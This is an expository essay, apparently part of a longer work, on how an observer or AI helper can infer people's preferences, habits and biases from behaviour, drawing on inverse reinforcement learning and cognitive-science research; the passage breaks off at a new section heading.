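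The observer can also use behaviour to infer a person's past environment. Jumping is better only if more than half of the menus in this person's past were alphabetical, so a jump in a jumbled menu is evidence that most of them were. The jump also illustrates a point that Lewis and colleagues stress, that the best program for a limited mind can still produce poor choices.

They distinguish four kinds of explanation, depending on whether a researcher appeals to limits, to a different past, or to both.

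| | Adapted to the present task | Adapted to other surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on processing | Optimality | Ecological optimality |
| Limits on processing | Bounded optimality | Ecological bounded optimality |

A researcher should appeal to an agent's limits or past only when an explanation without them fails, because otherwise the behaviour is no evidence for either. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that even then, different limits or a different past might fit the behaviour equally well.

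One proposed example of ecological optimality comes from a reasoning puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but many people choose A and 4. Oaksford and Chater explained this by proposing that people look for informative evidence and are used to rules about rare things.

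For instance, suppose that 10% of the guests at a party ate the mushrooms and 20% are ill. Someone wants to know whether everyone who ate the mushrooms became ill, or whether the two are unrelated. In the first case, half of the ill guests and none of the healthy ones ate the mushrooms. In the second, a tenth of each group did. If both possibilities are equally likely at first, asking an ill guest what they ate yields nearly three times as much information on average as asking a healthy one (0.15 bits against 0.05). Asking an ill guest corresponds to turning over the 4. An observer who had only seen people do the card task would probably conclude that they were bad at logic.

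### Drivers and menus

Researchers can test such explanations by deriving a policy from the task and comparing it with what people do. In *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation Under Uncertainty*, Jokinen, Kujala and Oulasvirta (2020) asked 12 experienced drivers to steer a simulated car along a gently curving motorway at 60 or 120 km/h. While steering, they searched a small screen for a three-letter target among six or nine items.

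One part of the model steers, another searches the screen, and a supervisor assigns the eyes to one or the other. While the eyes are on the screen, the model's estimate of the car's position in the lane becomes less and less certain, so the expected value of the driving task falls. The supervisor learns by reinforcement when to look back at the road. Jokinen and colleagues set the model's parameters without fitting any to the drivers' behaviour. They took most from earlier research or from the task, and adjusted one, the steering noise, by hand until the simulated driving was reliable but not perfect.

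| Measure | R² | Average error relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Time per search | 0.95 | 43% |
| Sideways movement in the lane | 0.88 | 35% |
| Number of glances at the screen | 0.93 | 31% |
| Length of each glance | 0.80 | 29% |
| Number of lane departures | 0.49 | not given |

The high R² values show that the model's averages rose and fell with people's across conditions. The model predicted the direction of the difference correctly in 52 of 60 comparisons. But its errors were large, mainly because it searched faster than people did. Jokinen and colleagues conclude that the model leaves out some of the limits people work under.

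*The Emergence of Interactive Behaviour* (Chen, Bailly and colleagues, 2015) applied the same approach to menus. Its simulated user gained 10,000 points for choosing the right command, lost 10,000 for a wrong one, and lost one point for every millisecond. It could read a command only by looking straight at it, though it could usually make out the length of the commands just above and below. After 20 million practice searches, it had learned where to look without anybody programming a strategy. In menus with two groups of four related commands, it used the first command in each group to decide whether to read the rest.

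The researchers compared how often the model and people looked at the target in different positions. R² was 0.84 for alphabetical menus, 0.80 for grouped menus and 0.65 for unordered menus. The model overestimated how much alphabetical order helps people.

For this comparison, Chen, Bailly and colleagues trained the model on menus like those in the experiment, so the result supports bounded optimality but not the idea that people carry over habits from elsewhere. They explored that possibility only in simulation, using the properties of 1,049 menus from 60 Apple applications. A model trained on alphabetical menus searched them quickly but did worse on the other two kinds. A model trained on disordered menus took equally long on all three kinds, because it had never learned to use the order. An observer who saw a person search like that might wrongly conclude that the person didn't know the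 alphabet.

### Watching someone learn

An observer can learn more from behaviour that is still changing than from behaviour that has settled. The helper in the ramp example assumed that the woman's leftover habit was permanent, so ten mornings on the ramp raised the probability of the habit from 30% to 42%. Suppose instead that a person with this habit has a 10% chance each morning of noticing the open staircase and using it from then on. If nothing else changes, ten mornings on the ramp lower the probability of the habit to 20%, because a woman with the habit would probably have noticed the staircase by then.

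Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people already behave almost optimally, which makes beginners hard to interpret. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the learner's improvement as evidence. In its example, Alice learns a board game by playing against her grandfather. Bob, who doesn't speak their language, watches her improve and tries to work out the rules.

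The observer assumes that each new policy favours the actions that had the highest value under the old one:

π₂(a|s) ∝ exp( Q₁(s, a) / α )

Q₁(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing with the old policy π₁, and α sets how random the new policy is. The old policy matters because a good move for a beginner can differ from a good move for an expert. Alice might avoid a strong opening because she would mishandle the moves that follow it. If Bob assumed she was an expert, he would conclude that the opening was bad. With two successive policies, he can correct for her inexperience:

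r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ E[ KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) ]

KL measures how much the two policies differ in the next state, and E averages over the possible next states. The result can differ from the true reward, but only in ways that leave the best policy unchanged.

In a small simulated grid, the learner's two policies scored −19.7 and 0.7. An observer that knew both policies exactly recovered a reward function and used it to learn a policy that achieved the maximum score of 5.7. When the observer saw only 1,000 moves from each successive policy, it still outperformed three of the four kinds of learner on average. But Jacq and colleagues warn that the recovered reward may not remain valid if the environment starts to respond differently to actions. This could be a problem for a helper, because its help may change the effects of a person's actions.

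Another difficulty is that nobody can see a person's policy directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes an observer that receives the learner's policy parameters after every update, which is possible only if the learner is a machine. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, estimate the policies from behaviour by pooling neighbouring attempts. A larger pool provides more data but includes more behaviour from when the learner knew less or more, so a very large pool can make the estimate worse. Their method still requires knowing how fast the learner learns, and they tested it only on simulated learners.

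In comparable work with people, Bailly, Duarte and colleagues model how menu searches change with practice, and use eye tracking to infer whether someone is reading the items in order, looking at random or recalling where the command is.

### Is it a habit or a goal?

Suppose the woman takes the ramp because a kiosk beside it sells coffee. If she gives up coffee and still takes the ramp the next morning, she either is following a habit or has some other reason. Psychologists use the same logic in *outcome devaluation* tests, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats in the early 1980s.

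*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* describes a test for whether an action is habitual or goal-directed. The researcher first trains an animal or person to do something for a reward, then makes the reward less attractive without involving the action, for instance by pairing a food with a toxin. Finally, the researcher lets the subject act again but withholds the reward, so that the subject cannot learn afresh what the action leads to. The researcher classes the action as a habit if it continues as before and as goal-directed if it becomes less frequent.

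*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* trained mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before each test, the mice had 45 minutes' access to either that flavour or another one. Mice with limited training pressed less after having the flavour they had worked for, so their presses were goal-directed. Another test, *contingency degradation*, changes the effect of the action but not the value of the reward. Pressing the lever now prevents the reward, and an animal that keeps pressing is showing a habit.

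Researchers have often produced habits in rats by training them for longer, but have found this much harder in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that contingency degradation could not detect the habits they tried to induce.

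In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the reward keeps some of its value. The woman may have given up coffee but still enjoy chatting to the person at the kiosk. So even after seeing her take the ramp 200 times, a helper can't identify a habit without a good estimate of what she wants.

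### Adapting to the helper

A helper is also part of a person's environment, so the person adapts to it. For this reason, Howes and colleagues think a cooperative agent needs more than an estimate of its partner's state. Ho and Griffiths make a similar point for an audience of engineers, and add that people will also try to interpret the machine. The Lucas critique describes a related problem in economics.

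An invented example shows how much this can matter. A driver gains 1 point for every second spent reading a screen. Steering errors during a glance of t seconds lose the driver c × t² points on average, and after each glance the driver has to watch the road for 1 second. The driver therefore averages (t − ct²)/(t + 1) points per second, which is highest when t = √(1 + 1/c) − 1. Without assistance, c is 1/3 and the best glance lasts 1 second. A steering assistant then reduces c to 1/8.

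| Situation | Length of glance | Cost of steering errors per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 second | 10 points |
| Assistant, driver does not adapt | 1 second | 3.8 points |
| Assistant, driver adapts halfway | 1.5 seconds | 6.8 points |
| Assistant, driver adapts fully | 2 seconds | 10 points |

A designer who assumed drivers would behave as before would expect steering errors to fall by more than 60%. But if drivers adapt fully, steering errors do as much harm as before, and drivers use the whole benefit to read the screen.

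Real drivers seem to adapt in this direction. In *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025) extended the earlier driving model to cars with a system that keeps them in the centre of the lane. They set the model's free parameters using the laboratory data, then compared its predictions with 27,676 episodes of touchscreen use in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles on real roads. Drivers looked at the screen for longer when the system was on and for less time at higher speeds. The model predicted both effects, with an R² of 0.97, though it had only six averages to match (three speed ranges, each with the system on or off).

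The data can't show that lane-centring caused the longer glances, because cruise control was also on during the assisted episodes and drivers may have chosen to use both on easier roads. The model predicted glances that were too long with assistance on and too short with it off, so it exaggerated the difference between the two. People may therefore adapt less than is optimal, but the mismatch could also arise because the model leaves out other traffic and pedestrians.

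People can also adapt their reasoning to the kind of help they get. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people use explanations of an AI's decisions to predict what it will decide. They identified seven reasoning strategies in a study with 24 participants, then modelled people as choosing between strategies by weighing each one's chance of producing a right answer against the time it takes. In a further study with 340 participants, this model fitted people's answers better than four simpler alternatives. But the model includes only the strategies that the researchers specified, so it could not predict that people would invent a new one.

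These results support the claim that a helper has to predict adaptation, but give weaker support to the proposal by Howes and colleagues that it should do so by calculating approximately optimal policies. Such a calculation predicts the behaviour people will eventually settle on, but not how long they will take to reach it. Chen, Bailly and colleagues state that their 20 million practice searches are a way to find the best policy, not a model of how people learn. A helper that rearranges a menu needs to predict what its user will do the next day, when the user may still reach for the old position.

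People may also have adapted to conditions that differ from the ones they now face. A driver who has used lane-centring only in dry weather can learn to take long glances away from the road, which are reasonable in those conditions but dangerous in snow. Computational rationality can model this driver as having adapted to roads without snow, but the helper then has to know what the driver has experienced. It can also model slow learners by assuming that learning takes time and effort. To avoid using this assumption only to explain failed predictions after the fact, an observer could estimate how much time and effort learning takes from how quickly someone adjusted to one change, then use that estimate to predict how quickly they will adjust to the next.

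## When is behaviour not enough to settle the matter?

An observer can fail to infer a person's mental state from their behaviour for three reasons. The observer may have too little data, several explanations may fit any amount of data equally well, or the observer's model of how people turn wants and beliefs into actions may be wrong.

More observations of the same kind fix only a shortage of data. Suppose someone orders tea on 7 of 10 mornings, and the observer wants to know whether their usual rate is 60% or 80%. From equal priors, the posterior probability is 52% for the 60% rate and 48% for the 80% rate. If the person has ordered tea on 80 mornings after 100, the odds are more than 9,000 to one in favour of the 80% rate. When explanations predict the behaviour equally well, as three of the explanations for the woman's use of the ramp do, more data of the same kind leaves their relative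 probabilities where the prior put them. A wrong model is harder to notice because the posterior narrows as it would under a correct model, but around a false answer.

### One habit, three minds

The explanations for the ramp at least make different predictions for a morning when ice closes it. Some explanations never differ. Suppose the woman has only two possible actions and takes the ramp every time. Here are three accounts of her:

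| Account | Reward for the ramp | Reward for the stairs | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the ramp, whatever the rewards are |

A helper that believed the rational account would keep the ramp free of ice. If it believed the anti-rational account, it would conclude that she makes herself miserable every morning and would try to get her onto the stairs. If it believed the indifferent account, it would have no reason to do anything.

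Watching her in other buildings doesn't settle the matter. The option with the highest reward under R always has the lowest reward under −R, so the rational and anti-rational women would act alike everywhere. The indifferent woman would act the same way too if her list of what to do were extended to cover each building.

### Why simplicity does not break the tie

Most people would reject the last two accounts as needlessly strange. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot justify this by preferring simple explanations. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. They also assume that the observer already knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly,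 so it has nothing more to learn from watching. The argument has six steps:

1. The observer has only the policy to go on, and has to explain it with a planner and a reward function.
2. A planner can be any function from reward functions to policies.
3. Therefore every reward function fits every policy.
4. Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
5. The pair that people would accept as a reasonable account of the person is considerably more complex.
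6. Therefore a preference for simplicity favours absurd pairs, and the observer needs other assumptions, which it cannot get from observation.

Step 3 holds because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π. This matters in practice because Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever a helper does in such ignorance, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

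For step 4, Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. Running any pair that fits gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into an absurd pair. One such pair is the indifferent person, and another is a person who receives a reward of 1 for exactly what they do in each situation and 0 for anything else. Under the second pair, nobody ever makes a mistake, so someone who searches the same kitchen twice for a phone wanted to search it twice. Because these absurd pairs take only a few extra lines, they can't be much longer than the simplest pair that fits. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function likewise barely changes the length.

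### How well the premises hold up

Step 1 leaves out everything an observer could learn by looking inside the person, but a brain scan might not solve the problem either. A reader of a post by Armstrong asked whether a complete and perfect model of a human brain would help, and guessed that it would not without a further rule for inferring beliefs and preferences from the model. Such a rule would itself be an assumption about which processes count as wanting something. Step 1 also assumes that people have a reward function. If they don't, no pair is the true one, although a helper still has to decide what would be good for the woman.

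Step 2 is so permissive that it allows a planner that works one way in one building and another way next door. Researchers can rule out many strange pairs by requiring the same planner in similar situations, but this doesn't rule out the anti-rational woman, because she is perfectly consistent. Evolution wouldn't have eliminated her for pursuing what she hates either, because she eats, sleeps and avoids danger exactly as the rational woman does.

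Computational rationality restricts planners in a more principled way, by allowing only those that do well within a person's limits. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could in theory provide a prior over planners, but object that it seems extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly evolution's goals. The second objection applies only to versions of the theory that take utility from evolution. A researcher can avoid it by taking utility from a person's own wants, but then has to know those wants already.

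Step 4 depends on the programming language, because somebody could invent one in which the reasonable pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to languages in which operations such as "find the largest" and "put a minus sign in front" are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages.

Step 5 is the least secure and is presented as a conjecture. The evidence offered for it is that judgments about rationality contain a great deal of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include the size of each such effect. Judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and individuals sometimes reverse theirs after hearing an argument. People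 have also thought about the problem for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring what people want from how they behave.

This evidence is mostly about how people judge one another, and those judgements could be complicated even if the process in the woman's head were fairly simple. The shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might work by simulating that process. An absurd pair would then have to contain the whole simulation plus the code that disguises it. If the prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of program, ten extra bits make the absurd pair about a thousand times less probable. Simplicity might therefore rule out the indifferent woman, but it would do little to rule out the anti-rational one, because the instructions "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are about equally long.

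So the conclusion still holds if step 5 is false, because simplicity alone doesn't determine the sign of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann do not think this makes inference hopeless. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient.

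### What else an observer can use

One reply is that an observer may use psychology because it is evidence about people. Tests can show that psychological assumptions are useful. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict choices between gambles, in which entrants could learn from data on 90 pairs of gambles. Models by psychologists and economists tended to beat general machine learning methods, and the best model combined known rules of thumb. An observer with little data on one person has good reason to start from such models. But the experiments behind them assume that participants would rather win money than lose it. Hardly anyone would dispute this normative assumption, though no record of choices between gambles could prove it.

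Speech, gaze and response times provide other kinds of data. If the woman says her knees hurt, the observer learns more than it would from watching her every morning for another year. Response times can show how strongly someone prefers an option they always choose. Ho and Griffiths describe models in which people gather evidence until one option seems better, and in such models close decisions usually take longer. A person who always chooses tea over coffee probably likes it much more if they choose instantly, but may hardly care if they hesitate every day. The observer still has to assume something about how words and pauses relate to wants, because an anti-rational woman would also say she likes the ramp if that were what she least wanted to do.

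An observer can also watch people in more varied conditions, which settles many ordinary cases where two explanations fit the same behaviour. Suppose a man takes an unreliable lift that is fast on half of his trips and slow on the rest. The stairs are worth 2 points to him. He may enjoy the ride itself, which is then worth 4 on every trip, or he may care about speed, so that a fast trip is worth 8 and a slow one 0. The lift averages 4 either way, so he takes it every day. If the lift becomes permanently slow, he will keep using it if he enjoys the ride, but switch to the stairs if he cares about speed.

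*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves how much ambiguity remains when an observer knows someone's policy exactly. If the person follows softmax choice, the reward functions that fit the policy differ only in ways like the two accounts of the lift, or by amounts that cancel out along every path. They all rank every policy in the same order, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. If the person always acts optimally, the observer can work out which policies are best but usually not how the others compare. In both cases, a slight change in the environment is enough to remove the guarantee, and two reward functions that were equivalent before the change can then differ by the maximum amount on Skalse and Abate's measure.

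A helper can ask the man what he likes about the lift instead of waiting for it to break down. It can also tell him on some mornings that the lift is running slowly and see what he does.

### Separating kindness from taste

Changing a person's company can reveal as much as changing the building. Suppose Ana cooks soup whenever she shares a kitchen with Ben, who loves it. She may like soup herself, or she may have no interest in soup but care about Ben. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, write the two motives as

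total reward = own reward + λ × average reward of the others

The altruism level λ is zero for someone who ignores other people, positive for someone who wants them to do well, and negative for someone who wants them to do badly. If Ana cooks soup with Ben, and soup is worth 2 to him, her total is 2 either if soup is also worth 2 to her and her λ is 0, or if she gets nothing from the soup herself and her λ is 1. If she cooks with Carla, who doesn't care about soup, her total is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

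Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this works in general if the observer sees each person in two groups and people behave differently enough in them. People's policies then determine every λ exactly and each person's own rewards up to a constant. One extra person is enough to form the groups. For example, three people who work in pairs can form three pairs, with each person in two of them.

They tested the idea on simulated agents in randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The observer saw 200 runs of 1,000 steps. When all the runs came from a single group, the best method's error in estimating altruism was 0.352, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. When the same number of runs came from four different groups, the error fell to 0.024. Another method did almost as well with one group (0.059) as with four (0.040), but it was less reliable in games with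 four players.

They also simulated a kitchen in which two of three slightly spiteful chefs worked each shift. They used the inferred rewards to build a partner with any chosen level of altruism towards a chef. When the rewards were inferred from data on all three pairs of chefs, more altruistic partners left the chef better off. A rival method that learned from one pair did not separate a chef's spite from the chef's own tastes. Making its partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes did harm.

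The result depends on strong assumptions: the agents know one another's tastes, each is equally altruistic towards everybody, and the proof requires softmax choice. A real Ana might be fond of Ben and not of Carla, and her fondness would then appear in the formula as a taste for soup that disappears in Carla's company. Assuming that people roughly maximise their reward also rules out the anti-rational account from the start.

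### Confident and wrong

An observer with a wrong model of a person can end up knowing less than when it started. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person in a small grid who takes a nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer that assumes softmax choice concludes that the distant reward can't be much better than the nearby one.

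This can go wrong quickly. In an invented example, the distant reward is worth 4 and the nearby one 1. The observer starts out 99% sure of these values, and the alternative is that both rewards are worth 1. With β at 1, and ignoring the cost of walking, softmax gives a 4.7% chance of choosing the nearby reward in the first case and 50% in the second. After the person takes the nearby reward five times, the observer is 99.9% sure that both are worth 1.

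Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe a ship's captain who most wants to reach port A, but the route passes close to dangerous water. Knowing they are under mental strain, the captain heads for port B because the route there leaves room for mistakes. Even with data from infinitely many voyages, standard inverse reinforcement learning would rule out the captain's true reward function, because a perfect navigator with those rewards would sail to A.

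Some errors do less damage, and Skalse and Abate worked out which ones an observer can tolerate under each standard model of behaviour. An observer that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can tolerate none. One that assumes softmax choice can have the wrong β and still rank all policies correctly. If it only needs to find the best policy, it can be wrong about almost everything else, as long as the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one. This is reassuring if the person is merely careless, but a short-sighted person's most frequent action may be a bad one.

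Neither model is robust to even a tiny error in the discount factor γ. Suppose entering a room brings 990 points and leaving it on the next step takes away 1,000. For someone with a γ of 0.99, the later loss counts as 990, so the visit is worth nothing and they behave exactly like someone with no interest in the room. With a γ of 0.98, the loss counts as 980 and the visit is worth 10 points. A helper that had attributed these rewards to the person and planned with 0.98 could therefore sacrifice things they do care about to send them into the room.

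Small errors about the effects of actions can do similar damage. The result is worrying because nobody can observe a person's discount factor, but it describes the worst case over all possible reward functions. Few people have huge rewards that almost exactly cancel, so an observer can give such reward functions a low prior. Skalse and Abate likewise note that their proof about small errors in the observed policy relies on people who care very little about anything, and that it would be natural to exclude them.

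Chan and colleagues used simulations to measure how much a wrong model of a person's biases harms inference. They simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, by changing parts of the equation for V. They then compared an observer that knew the bias with one that assumed softmax choice. The softmax observer could have done better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior. An observer that knew the type of bias but misjudged its strength usually did much better than the softmax observer. So did one that knew the person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for short-sightedness.

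They used simulated people partly because the true rewards of real people are unknown. An experimenter who inferred those rewards from choices or statements would have to make assumptions about the participants' biases, and could be wrong in the same way as the observer.

### Learning the bias from data

If researchers can't list every bias, an observer might instead learn from behaviour how a person plans. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) motivate this with a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An observer that attributed the delay to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and a helper could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

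Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident. Half of the 12 also made softmax errors. The observer trained a neural network to imitate the person's planner and then searched for rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. Shah and colleagues scored the inferred rewards by how much of the person's maximum possible reward a perfect planner would earn if it used them.

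| What the observer assumed or learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal behaviour | 67.0% |
| Assumed softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. With nothing to favour sensible planners, the network learned a planner and rewards that fitted the behaviour, but the rewards were almost unrelated to what the person wanted. This method still predicted actions best. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 62% and 64% for the two methods that recovered most of the reward.

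The advantage of learning the bias is less clear than the averages suggest. Neural networks plan imperfectly, and an exact planning program that assumed optimal behaviour scored 96% or more on five of the six kinds of people who made no random errors, better than either successful learning method. But its score fell to 9% for people who planned perfectly and then made random (softmax) errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for the foreseeable future, observers will need to compromise between learning from data and building in known biases. Planning networks may have improved since 2019, but a better network would still need known rewards or a sensible starting point.

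### When irrationality helps

Biases can also make people easier to understand, because how often someone errs reveals how strong their preference is. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee always takes tea, however small the difference. Someone who chooses by a softmax rule with β = 1 takes tea 73% of the time if it is worth 1 point more than coffee and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 points more.

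Chan and colleagues tested this in 20 small random environments with 64 possible sets of rewards. They gave the observer a correct model of each simulated person, so any difference in accuracy came from the behaviour. Given enough data, the observer learned more from a biased person than from a fully rational one for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. But many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the inference worse.

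In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and an observer tried to work out which of four sets of preferences the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so the observer gained only 0.004 units of information from them. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed swerved off the road to overtake, and the observer gained 0.696 units. The answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers gives 0.693 units, so the observer learned roughly whether a driver who planned three steps ahead cared a lot about speed.

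Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. Their finding is encouraging for an observer of everyday life, but the observer needs a correct model of the bias to use it. For example, if a short-sighted driver leaves the road, an observer that assumes the driver is far-sighted would have to explain why the driver chose to do so.

### What to report when explanations tie

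An observer should report which of its probabilities come from behaviour and which come only from the prior. For the woman on the ramp, the observer can give the anti-rational account a probability close to zero, but it should state this as an assumption, because even ten thousand mornings of observation would not make that account any less probable relative to the rational one.

Behaviour can also fail to distinguish between the ordinary explanations. If her leftover habit is permanent, the probabilities of inability, ignorance and habit eventually settle at 17%, 33% and 50%. These figures only reflect the observer's priors, so the 50% is not evidence for habit. Another observer, who initially thought inability three times as likely as habit, would end with 50%, 33% and 17% after watching the same mornings. The probability of inability should therefore be reported as between 17% and 50%,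 depending on the prior. If the observer also allows for explanations it hasn't thought of, such as the colleague who smokes on the staircase, all these figures should be somewhat lower.

Suppose the helper then tells her about the staircase, and she takes the ramp again the next morning. Ignorance no longer explains her choice. If habit would also have kept her on the ramp, the first observer now puts the probability that she can't climb stairs at 25%, and the second puts it at 75%. The observers disagree more than before, although both updated correctly on the same evidence. The helper could narrow the disagreement by asking her whether she can climb stairs, or by waiting for a morning when ice closes the ramp.

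## Why is explaining behaviour different from predicting it?

A prediction of behaviour gives the probability of an action a in a situation s, written P(a | s), where s comes from the same mix of situations the observer has already seen. An explanation identifies what caused the action, so it must also imply what the person would do if someone changed one of those causes, z. This is written P(a | do(z)), where "do" means that someone changes z rather than merely observing a change in it.

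Something can predict behaviour accurately without explaining it. Suppose a man uses the stairs on dry days and the ramp on wet days, when the steps are slippery. His umbrella predicts that he will take the ramp almost perfectly, but hiding it on a wet day would not make him take the stairs, because he uses the ramp to avoid slipping.

The woman who takes the ramp every morning is a harder case because all four explanations of her behaviour predict that she will take it again tomorrow (assuming that any dislike she has of stairs is strong).

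| Explanation | Tomorrow, if nothing changes | If ice closes the ramp | If the helper tells her about the stairs | If the stairs get a handrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly dislikes stairs | Ramp | Climbs the stairs | Ramp, since she already knew | Stairs, if she was afraid of falling |
| Cannot climb stairs | Ramp | Cannot get in | Ramp | Ramp, unless support was all she lacked |
| Does not know of the staircase | Ramp | Looks for another way in | Stairs | Ramp, since she never sees it |
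| Keeps a route from when it was closed | Ramp | Climbs the stairs | Ramp, at least at first | Ramp |

An observer that has learned only to predict can fill in just the "nothing changes" column. The handrail column also shows that some explanations are more detailed than others. Knowing that she dislikes stairs is enough to work out what she does when ice closes the ramp, but to work out how a handrail would affect her choice, the helper has to know what she dislikes about stairs.

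*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 47% of people who received a summons for a low-level offence in New York City missed their hearing. The justice system treats such people as unwilling to come and threatens them with arrest. But the summons form was confusing, and when researchers moved the time and place of the hearing near the top, missed appearances fell by 7 percentage points. Some people had therefore been missing court because of the form, and a forecast of who would fail to appear could have been very accurate without revealing this. The 7-point drop accounts for only a small part of the missed hearings, and some of the other people who missed theirs may well have been unwilling to come.

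### When behaviour is the wrong target

Developers train much of the software that learns from human behaviour only to predict outcomes such as clicks, purchases or diagnoses, and judge it by how often it is right. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that prediction is often the wrong target, because the developers want to know about a mental state that the data do not record. They call working back from behaviour to the mental state an *inversion problem*, and compare it to sonar, which uses the physics of sound in water to calculate distances from the return times of echoes. Interpreting behaviour also requires a theory, but this is easier to overlook than it is with echoes because we feel that we can read behaviour directly.

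The main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. This works well for milk, but the owner cannot resist any Doritos in the house, and used to cope by buying only a few small bags. The pantry replaces these with large bags, then orders even more, and the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to.

The pantry correctly predicts that the owner will eat whatever it orders, and more data of this kind would only make its predictions more precise. The small bags were a better clue to why the owner eats Doritos. They suggest a self-control problem, because someone who simply loved Doritos would have had little reason to ration them. To use that clue, the pantry needs a theory of why people restrict their own choices.

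Software that reads X-rays has a similar problem. Developers usually train it on what radiologists said about past X-rays, because they rarely have an independent record of what was wrong with the patient. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. Developers want the radiologists' expertise, but a program that imitates radiologists also learns their mistakes.

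When a program learns to predict radiologists' readings of X-rays, the harm done by their mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. If tired radiologists make mistakes at random, a program that learns the most common reading of each kind of X-ray will average out many of them. If they tend to overlook faint shadows, the program will learn to overlook them too. Recording how long each radiologist had been at work would help, because the program could then estimate what they would have said in the first hour of the shift. But a developer who cared only about prediction would use the same record to forecast the tired readings more accurately. Using the first-hour estimate instead requires assuming that tiredness makes readings less accurate.

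Some evidence suggests that the problem affects real products. A Facebook audit that shares two authors with the paper found that the News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India, even after adjusting for users' interest in the posts. Users said they valued posts from both groups about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends did not show the same pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is because people scroll through posts almost automatically but choose friends with more care. The two tools differ in other ways, so the comparison alone is weak evidence, but a laboratory experiment in which time pressure seemed to increase the bias supports their explanation.

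Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing actions that take different amounts of thought, such as clicking on a post and writing a comment. Suppose the preference for one's own group is 12 points in clicks and 6 points in comments. In fully considered choices, the preference might be zero if the bias keeps falling with more thought, or 5 points if it levels off. The data don't include choices more considered than comments, so estimating that preference depends on a mathematical model of how bias changes with thought. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that psychology rarely provides such a model, since most of its theories give the direction of an effect but not its size.

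A company could also survey a small sample of users about what they want, then use the answers to interpret everyone else's clicks. Even a partial inversion can be useful. Search engines improved when researchers accounted for people's tendency to click on results near the top of the page, although nobody had a complete model of how searchers think.

### Forecasts that fail when somebody uses them

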